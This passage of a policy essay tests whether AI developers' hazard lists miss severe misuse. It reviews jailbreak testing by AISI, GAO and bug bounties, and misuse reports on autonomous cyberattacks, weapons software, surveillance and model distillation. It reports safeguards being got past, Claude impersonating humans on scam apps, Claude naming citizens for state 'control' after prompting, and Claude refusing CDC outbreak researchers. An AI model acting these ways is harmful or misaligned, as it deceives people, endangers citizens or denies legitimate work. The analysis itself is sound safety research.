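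OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. It may have meant severity, because its explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, and propaganda that swings an election might fall well short of that. thezvi thought the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted that a harm society can correct after it starts may not need to be on the list, but objected that people persuaded by a model may no longer want to correct anything. He also doubted that society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and complained that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a Research Category.

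*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing persuasion risk before release, and included objections from other critics. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said that it ignored context, because persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks a lower priority just as their systems seemed to be getting closer to posing them.

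An AI safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapon or a cyberattack. He has a point about testing. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, so a high score for persuasiveness doesn't show danger as clearly as a high score for helping novices make pathogens. But a hazard can be severe even if it is hard to measure.

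Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) made the opposite choice to OpenAI's and added harmful manipulation to its framework, building on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The two developers had considered much the same hazard and disagreed about whether it belonged on a list. Whether or not OpenAI was right, it knew about the danger and made a judgement to leave it out.

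OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework names harmful manipulation again, but under the timing rule that probably doesn't make it a listed hazard. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other categories and none for manipulation. Its monitoring after release is a real safeguard, but OpenAI was already investigating influence operations in early 2025, so the new entry doesn't seem to have led to that monitoring. If a manipulation campaign did severe damage, it would count as a list failure by choice, although the people behind it would still have had to get past some defences.

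The April 2025 update also left out a pathway to harm by choice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose. OpenAI says that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. A misuser who got dangerous help from an untested fine-tuned model would be pursuing a harm on OpenAI's list through a pathway OpenAI knew about.

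### Four invented cases

If someone built a conventional bomb with a chatbot's help and killed 60 people, that would strictly speaking be a list failure, because no category in the Preparedness Framework covers conventional bombs. But OpenAI left them out deliberately, since every developer knows that bombs exist and OpenAI reserves its list for harms that could kill thousands. The omission is harder to defend in OpenAI's governance framework, where the bar is 50 deaths and none of the four categories covers conventional explosives. The case gives the optimizer argument almost no support, because that argument depends on the next option being about as harmful as the blocked one. Even if the bomber had first asked for help with a pathogen and been refused, the bomb would have been a much less destructive weapon.

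Any example of a harm that no one has described must be hypothetical, because giving a real one would describe it. Suppose some misusers killed thousands of people by a mechanism that appeared in no framework, research paper or government assessment, and that no existing test or safeguard could have caught. This would be a list failure by ignorance at the category level, and the strongest support human misuse could give the argument. The support would be weaker if the misusers had found the mechanism by accident, because that would show that the list was incomplete, but not that an adversary had defeated it by searching.

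An unforeseen harm might also depend on a capability for which the developer already has safeguards. OpenAI described its 2023 categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision. If an unforeseen plan required advanced hacking, the cybersecurity safeguards might stop it even though nobody had predicted what the hacking was for.

A cyberattack that someone assembles from many requests, each harmless by itself, is harder to classify. The list includes cyberattacks, but it may not include this pathway. If the developer had only considered requests one at a time, the list failed because the developer didn't know about the pathway. If the developer had foreseen the problem and was monitoring for it, the pathway was listed and the monitoring failed. The same attack could therefore count as a different kind of failure depending on what the developer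 had foreseen.

Where the list did fail, the case supports the argument fairly well, because the misuser found a method just outside the developer's prohibitions that achieved the same result as a prohibited one. Gaps like this may be common. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and are less systematic about the setting in which people use it. However, a developer can be excused for not knowing about a gap only until the first attack through it becomes public, and if it still has no defence after that, it has chosen to leave the gap open.

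Finally, suppose someone invents a jailbreak and gets useful advice about a pathogen that the developer's tests and classifiers cover. This is a safeguard failure caused by a new technique, and it may be only partial. OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users can rest on the model's resistance to jailbreaks, on monitoring that catches misusers before they do too much damage, or on giving access only to people it trusts. A jailbreak defeats the model's resistance, but monitoring may still catch the person who used it. Adding entries to the hazard list would not have prevented the failure, so the case is little evidence for the argument about lists.

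## Jailbreaks: endless new techniques against a fixed list of harms

The first of the four predictions was that new attack techniques would keep appearing after developers patched the old ones. Government testers have tried to break the safeguards on many well-known models, and developers have paid outsiders to do the same. The government testers have kept succeeding, although some kinds of request now take them hours of expert work instead of minutes.

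### No system has held against government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. When it tests safeguards, its staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's policies. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of malicious requests to the same model. These matter more than a single bad reply because someone trying to make a weapon or break into a network needs many answers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

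OpenAI's models did no better against requests for help with cyberattacks in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not verify the final fix.

OpenAI then searched much harder for weaknesses in the next model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, and a process for reproducing, blocking and retesting each one that people report. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the card by Penligent, a security company. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected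 further testing to turn up similar ones. This result supports the prediction and comes close to testing it directly.

OpenAI reports more progress with Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the checks included replaying jailbreaks that testers had found earlier and running new rounds of automated attacks. A model that resists old jailbreaks may still fall to a new one, so the improvement doesn't contradict what AISI expected.

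The *International AI Safety Report*, the broadest review of the evidence, has reached a similar view. Its second key update (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that prompt injections were succeeding less often. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something a model reads, such as a web page, and is related to a jailbreak but not quite the same. Aikido, another security company, reproduces a chart from the report's 2026 edition showing that success rates fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025, though most of the models remained vulnerable. Developers have responded by layering their defences so that one layer covers the gaps in another. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, following the report, compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese.

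### How long a break takes

AISI also records how much expert time each jailbreak takes. In its best-known comparison, it tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the testers had to invent a new jailbreak. They expect a novice would take far longer.

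That comparison covers only one pair of models, and the increase is far from universal. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies calls expert time a rough measure and gives several more figures. The table combines these figures with the results above.

| Model and type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
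| Leading model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattack | 6 hours |

The gap between the third and fourth rows matters most for hazard lists. The same model was about 30 times harder to break on biology than on other subjects, which Davies attributes to developers deliberately investing in defenses against a small set of dangerous requests. Some safeguards, such as a separate classifier, may cover only one category. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, since the developer can block more without annoying honest users. Both explanations are probably right. OpenAI and Anthropic each list biological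 weapons, and developers seem to have invested most in defending against the hazards they listed.

More capable models aren't automatically safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to defend because users can easily remove the refusals and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host.

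Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, with success rates as high as 88%, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. These results look worse than AISI's figures but need not conflict with them, because AISI timed the search for an attack that works reliably across a whole category, which is harder than getting some information. AISI also warns that a model's willingness to answer is a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

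### What the bug bounties found

Anthropic has published the fullest results from paid jailbreaking. In its first bounty, outsiders tried to get a model protected by prototype classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $15,000 to anyone who got detailed answers to all ten with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months, or roughly 16 hours each. Nobody succeeded, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

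In a later public challenge, however, four teams passed all eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. One of the four teams used a universal jailbreak, another used something close to one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. They shared $55,000.

Anthropic then replaced its first classifiers, which had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but made the model about 24% more expensive to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new system, which adds only about 1% to the cost and refuses far fewer harmless requests. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

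This is the best evidence against the prediction, but it is fairly weak. The prototype had also withstood a longer test, but participants in the public challenge then found a universal jailbreak for the classifiers. Anthropic thinks attackers can probably develop new strategies, and it still pays for them. Its automated system for finding jailbreaks has probably made the search easier for the defender too.

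### Open-ended in technique, bounded by cost

Human pressure looks open-ended in technique. AISI has beaten every system it has tried, and it beat GPT-5.6 again after each round of repairs. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he thinks developers are far from solving the problem. Yudkowsky's term "rich domain" fits natural language well, because nobody could list every way of asking for something.

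A developer could reply that each new technique takes a misuser time and skill, and that the effort required has risen sharply where it matters most. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices. A novice who once needed ten minutes and a published trick may now need a skill that few people have, which could end the attempt. A well-funded team would hardly notice losing a working day. The added effort therefore protects best against novices, and much less against a state or a professional criminal group.

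The effort a jailbreak takes also depends on whether someone has already published one that works. An expert may spend seven hours inventing a jailbreak, but once it is public, the next person may need only minutes, as AISI did with the first of its two models. Only one team in Anthropic's public challenge found a fully universal jailbreak, but many others could use it if that team published it. So the speed of patching may matter as much as the strength of the original defence. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, one purpose of the company's standing bounty is to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating.

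A successful jailbreak also doesn't always lead to harm. OpenAI designs its safeguards on the assumption that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and it looks for suspicious patterns within and across conversations. Some jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic found that certain attacks lowered a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as little as 32%. Developers can't count on this, because AISI's universal jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy only slightly, and Penligent reports that those for GPT-5.6 appeared to leave its hacking skills intact.

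The bounded reading fits biology best and is harder to apply to cyberattack, which OpenAI also lists. GPT-5.5 took six hours to break, and some attacks on its better-defended successor still took only hours. People who repair software ask much the same questions as those who attack it, so a developer that tightens its safeguards will block some of the repairers. Biology has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Next Web notes that Claude refused to help researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

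AISI hopes safeguards will create a delay, which it calls an adaptation buffer, between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when misusers can easily use it. It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, and on its view a safeguard that attackers eventually defeat may still have been worth building.

### Why a jailbreak is usually a safeguard failure

In nearly all this evidence, participants could invent their own techniques but were pursuing harms that developers had already listed. Anthropic gave its first participants ten forbidden questions, and AISI attacked GPT-5.5 with requests that OpenAI had flagged as malicious. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a later model, but only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research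 Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered the same sum in 2026 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions.

A successful jailbreak in one of these exercises therefore shows that a safeguard failed, not that the list of harms is incomplete. A dangerous request that the model answers without a jailbreak is better evidence of a gap in the list. AISI found that coverage could be uneven even within a category, and that models answered some malicious requests directly. In some of these cases, the developer may have trained the model to refuse and the training failed. In others, perhaps nobody had thought of the request, so the list included the category but not that pathway. AISI's published findings don't distinguish between the two.

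### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested chatbots on two scenarios it chose after talking to experts, rather than starting from the frameworks' lists. One was a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested the four most widely used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, randomly assigning two to each scenario. They didn't tell the developers.

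GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the investigators' requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, such as refusals, deleted material or a suspended account. The investigators got past the safeguards on all four using common techniques, and each platform produced usable attack plans in under 12 hours. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's seven hours, because GAO timed the production of a plan, while AISI timed the search for a jailbreak that works across a category.

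GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that they contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date on which the supposed event wasn't taking place. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* explains that the investigators assembled the plans themselves, adding material from outside sources and their own experience to the chatbots' answers. GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms.

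OpenAI's review of 325 responses shows how little a low failure rate may mean. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% broke OpenAI's rules, yet GAO still got what it wanted. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests, and OpenAI said its newer model, Astra, generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives when given the same requests. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, the tests used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

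Neither scenario fits the hazard lists of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. None of the three companies lists conventional explosives. The cyberattack categories of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would include hacking into the grid, but one of GAO's plans involved a drone and the other involved firearms, so both fall outside what a classifier for cyber requests is meant to detect.

Severity explains some of the omission. The 1995 Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people, far below the severity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but well above the one in its governance framework. The grid attack is harder to classify because the damage would depend on how much of the network failed and for how long.

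The developers had still forbidden this kind of help. Google's policy prohibits outputs that enable dangerous activities, and OpenAI's rules for its models require a refusal when the context shows illicit intent. Those wider rules, rather than the severe-risk lists, explain the refusals GAO encountered. If someone had carried out one of the plans, the safeguards behind the usage policy would have failed. It would also have been a list failure for the framework, because the developers had chosen to leave this kind of harm off the severe-risk lists.

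The tests give the optimizer argument only modest support. GAO's investigators chose explosives at the start, rather than turning to them after being refused help with a pathogen. They found that common techniques were enough outside the areas that developers guard most heavily, which agrees with AISI's ten-minute result for requests other than biology. GAO didn't try requests about biological weapons, so its tests can't show that those would have been harder.

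Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline group that planned the same attacks without a chatbot. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work. The result would affect whether these hazards belong on a list like OpenAI's, which includes only dangers that are new compared with the tools of 2021. People could already build vehicle bombs in 2021, but if chatbots now let someone with no training plan one in an afternoon, the hazard might pass that test, though it would still fail OpenAI's test of severity.

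## What malicious users did that the lists had not named

The third prediction was that the severe harms misusers cause would come disproportionately from outside the lists. Anthropic has published two large collections of evidence on how people misuse its Claude models, and Google has tracked hackers' use of AI in a series of reports. Most kinds of misuse Anthropic describes are not on its own hazard list. This seems to support the prediction, though not conclusively, because much of this misuse is less severe than the listed hazards and the companies chose which cases to publish.

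### 832 banned accounts

Cybersecurity has a much longer list than any safety framework. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE, sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or hiding from its defenders, and hundreds of techniques. It lists methods rather than harms, but if AI lets misusers invent new methods, some of what they do should match none of its entries.

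In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They then matched the techniques in the summaries to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. This gave them 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics, and every observation matched an entry.

People used most of these accounts for help with preparation. About 69% of the accounts were used to develop tools, usually malware, and 84% to avoid detection. Only 54 were used for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Those 54 accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts with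 at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

The perfect match with the catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts from a larger number that Anthropic had banned, because they knew enough about these to map the techniques used onto ATT&CK. They also seem to have counted a behaviour only if ATT&CK had an entry for it, since they later describe important behaviour that has none.

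### The most dangerous account

That behaviour was clearest in GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the suspected state-sponsored group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out because of the software it built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This software let the model carry out successive stages of an attack and decide for itself where to go next and which data to take. ATT&CK has entries for the individual steps but none for an AI that chains them together.

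This supports the optimizer argument in one way, because a long and detailed catalogue did not include the feature that set the most dangerous attacker apart. A defender who ranked attackers by the number of techniques they used would have placed GTG-1002 alongside dozens of medium-risk accounts.

But it also counts against the argument, because every step GTG-1002 needed was already in the catalogue. Unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's story, GTG-1002 took familiar steps in the usual order, with a machine doing the work. A network that could detect and stop those steps would have had a good chance of stopping the attack, whether a person or a model was choosing them.

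Some safety frameworks had also described what ATT&CK missed. By 2025, both Meta's list and OpenAI's Critical threshold covered models that carry out cyberattacks with little or no human direction. GTG-1002 may have fallen short of both, but Meta and OpenAI had anticipated this kind of danger. Anthropic, whose model GTG-1002 used, still has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The same attack could count as listed or unlisted depending on which company's model the attacker used.

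### Seven kinds of harm

The second collection is much broader. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a distillation case, used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. The table compares the report's seven areas with three developers' lists.

| Harm area | On Anthropic's framework list? | Anthropic's rule against it | On OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's list? |
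|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | No | Usage policy | Both |
| Influence operations | No | Usage policy | Google DeepMind; OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 |
| Surveillance | No | Usage policy | Neither |
| Scams and fraud | No | Usage policy | Neither |
| Biological misuse | Yes | Framework safeguards and regional access rules | Both |
| Conventional weapons | No | Usage policy | Neither |
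| Illicit distillation | No | Access rules | Neither |

Six of the seven areas are missing from Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic had foreseen them and had rules against them, which is why it could ban the accounts. A report about broken rules is unlikely to include a kind of harm that nobody has thought to prohibit, so the absence of such harms from this report is only weak evidence that none occurred.

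The cyber cases resemble those in the ATT&CK study. Anthropic says none of them relied on an entirely new technique and AI had mainly made attacks cheaper and faster. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and breached at least 14 of them. The hacktivist found a previously undocumented software flaw, but exploiting an unknown flaw is a familiar technique.

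The nine influence operations are a partial test of OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but few real people seem to have engaged with them. The operations that reached the largest genuine audiences used state broadcasters, which already had listeners. So far, these cases give little reason to think that OpenAI's decision was a serious mistake. But Anthropic often sees an operation while someone is still building it and relies on outside evidence for what happens afterwards, so it could miss a campaign that succeeded later.

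In the scam case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these fake users talking to at least 25,000 real people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so Claude almost never broke character. OpenAI's severity test excludes this kind of fraud.

### Weapons software

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons design, but its framework has no threshold for conventional weapons. Four of the six cases Anthropic describes involved software for the weapons themselves. In the only case with a live field test, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three missile and rocket programmes, including one for a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The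 group test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude what had gone wrong.

A small team of Russian freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones whose onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. They ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. A Chinese military researcher built a program for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through the project changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

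Leaving these weapons off a list of severe harms is harder to justify than leaving off scams, since missiles and drones can kill thousands of people in a war. A better justification is that armed forces already build them without AI. OpenAI's "net new" criterion would exclude such a danger, although Anthropic hasn't said it reasoned the same way. The Yemeni case weakens this justification somewhat. The group already had hardware and expertise, and Claude supplied the software labour it would otherwise have had to find. If small groups could now build guided weapons that they couldn't build in 2021, conventional weapons might meet OpenAI's criterion. However, Anthropic has no evidence that this group fielded a working weapon.

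If one of these weapons did kill a large number of people, that would be a failure of the list, but it would be little evidence for the optimizer argument. Nothing suggests that any of these people chose conventional weapons because Anthropic's framework left them out, since a missile engineer would want help with missiles whether or not the framework covered pathogens.

### Surveillance

The surveillance cases support the prediction better, because at least one of the systems is already in use. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant designed it to avoid a legal requirement for court orders. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers with other models, so the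 ban didn't shut it down.

Other users worked for security agencies in China and Iran. One Chinese office that collects intelligence on religious groups used to need many teams of analysts, and now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In another case, Claude refused to write a police report on potential troublemakers, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be brought under "control". Claude also refused when Iranian units openly asked for profiles of individuals, but it helped them build much of their software for identifying people online.

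Anthropic's usage policy prohibits all of this, so these cases are safeguard failures. The framework leaves them out deliberately. Severity is harder to judge here than in the other areas, because OpenAI measures it in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A government that can look up who its opponents are meeting may do enormous harm, little of which would appear in those figures. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, have documented that Mali's security services detain and abduct opposition figures and journalists, though Anthropic doesn't link any particular abduction to the platform.

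The Malian platform is probably the best example in the report of a large, successful harm from outside the list. The harm is also hard to reverse, which is one of the things OpenAI looks for in a hazard. But nobody had to be very inventive to think of it, since governments were tapping phones long before chatbots existed and Anthropic had prohibited this use by name. The case mainly shows that the frameworks' definition of severity leaves out some harms that many people would consider severe.

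### Copying the model

AI developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, and it attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese AI labs. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek, two other labs, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected exchanges for training.

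OpenAI has been drawing attention to the unauthorised copying of AI models since early 2025, and by February 2026 Google had blocked more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. Google and Anthropic both prohibit such copying, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's framework covers it.

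Copying a model doesn't injure anyone directly, but the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous skills in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If that is right, distillation is worse than one more gap in the list. It would make every listed harm available through a model without safeguards, as if every guard in the toy example had been removed at once.

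This may make distillation the most important omission, but there is little evidence of actual harm. Anthropic doesn't give an example of someone using a distilled model to cause severe harm. It also has a commercial reason to present copying as a safety problem, because it loses business when a competitor copies its models.

### Toxins the classifier let through

Anthropic published five biological cases. In the two that most resembled what its classifier was designed to catch, the classifier blocked the requests or limited the user to Anthropic's weakest models. In the other three, it let most or all of the work through.

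In case 3, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The application was about making a virus less harmful, and the classifier didn't block it, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful. In case 4, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to design molecules based on natural toxins, saying the aim was to develop medicines. In case 5, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the identities of some toxins vague in progress reports.

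Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. It banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it, not for the biology work itself.

In the toxin cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic had designed it to. It was meant to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds. A classifier that blocked them would also block people developing painkillers, because it can't tell the two groups apart by their technical questions.

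This pathway was probably on Anthropic's list, though that is not obvious. The company's second weapons threshold concerns help that would let a well-resourced team develop a new weapon, which is close to what a state programme of this kind could do if it wanted to. Anthropic had also tested for this. It says that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user, so it chose to aim its safeguards at novices rather than at this pathway. It is no longer sure that its current models are that far below the level.

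These cases match the logic of the third prediction better than the others, because the work that got through was work the safeguards didn't cover, even though it belonged to a single well-guarded category. They are still weak evidence of harm, since nobody is known to have made a weapon and toxins can't spread from person to person as a virus can.

### What Google found

Google's reports mainly cover hacking, which is on Google DeepMind's list, and they show how quickly attackers have handed work over to AI. In February 2026, Google's threat analysts still saw no "paradigm shift" among state-backed groups, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The criminals'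 own mistakes probably kept them from using it successfully.

By September, attackers were giving AI several connected tasks at a time. One used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. But Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

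Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system called exploit_agent that the company's analysts had found. It looks for flaws in popular web software, writes attacks and launches them with nobody directing it. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate the whole process. The operator seems to have been targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

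Exploit_agent is new, but it does a familiar kind of harm. It searches for flaws that software makers have just fixed, then attacks sites that haven't installed the fix. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* explains that language models are especially good at this because the fix shows them where to look. Finding an unknown flaw takes a much wider search. The figures partly fit that explanation. Disclosures and exploits of flaws nearly doubled between January and August 2026, while zero-days rose only from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, but zero-days then jumped to 22 in August.

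John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems with greater speed and scale. This agrees with what Anthropic found in its own cyber cases. If most hackers can get what they want through a known weakness, they have little reason to search for an unknown one. That makes them poor examples of the optimizer in the argument, although August's figure may be an early sign that searching is getting easier.

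Google and Anthropic also describe criminals who want the AI itself. Google uses the term LLMjacking for breaking into a company's cloud accounts and using its AI services at its expense. NTN24 reports that a victim can lose more than $100,000 in a day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who moved from robbing hotel booking companies to attacking about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal's stated goal was to get a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, and every attempt failed.

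Hazard lists mostly describe what someone could do with a model, so stealing access to one doesn't fit neatly under any of their headings. The money involved is far below any framework's threshold. But someone who gained access to an unreleased model might find its safeguards unfinished, and could then attempt any of the listed harms.

### Which cases get published

Anthropic says its cases are not typical, and that it chose the "most notable and novel" activity it had found. This selection favours harms the lists had not named, because a first report about missile software is more newsworthy than a fifth about phishing emails.

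Other biases work in the opposite direction. A company is most likely to catch the kinds of misuse it has built detectors for, and it tends to build the best detectors for the hazards on its list. It can also be reluctant to publish what it catches. Anthropic believes that before September 2026 no private company had published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Anyone counting published cases before then would have found none in the category developers guard most carefully, even though Anthropic had been investigating such cases since at least May. Companies also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and they can't report misusers they don't catch.

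A more basic problem is that nobody has published the number of attempts. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and 900 of them want something that isn't on the list, because far more people want to run scams than to build biological weapons. If there are no safeguards and half of all attempts succeed, 90% of the successes will be unlisted. If the developer then adds safeguards that stop 95% of the attempts at listed harms that would have succeeded, the unlisted share rises to more than 99%. Nearly everything in a threat report would be unlisted in both cases, so we can't tell whether safeguards raised the share without knowing how many people attempted each kind of harm.

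Anthropic comes closest to giving such a figure for biology. It examined 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of hostile countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of how rare worrying research is among these users, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 its classifier blocked, and it gives no similar count for weapons or surveillance.

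The other obstacle is that none of the cases described here is known to have reached even the lower of OpenAI's two severity thresholds, which is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. So these reports don't yet contain any clear examples of severe harm, listed or unlisted, from which to calculate what share comes from outside the lists.

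## Whether blocked misusers move to what is unguarded

The second prediction was that people blocked by a safeguard will move to something unguarded. Economists call this substitution, and criminologists call it displacement. Counterterrorism specialists were arguing about it long before chatbots existed, because the US government also had a list of hazards.

### Twenty-eight biological agents

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by how many people it expected terrorists to kill with each. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter in a 2008 critique by a US National Research Council committee, explains that DHS had adapted a method for studying accidents at nuclear reactors. The model split an attack into 17 stages, such as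 choosing a target, choosing an agent and producing it. Experts, most of them from a single contractor, estimated the probability of every outcome at each stage. DHS multiplied the probabilities along each sequence of outcomes to find how likely that attack was, then combined the result with the number of deaths it would cause.

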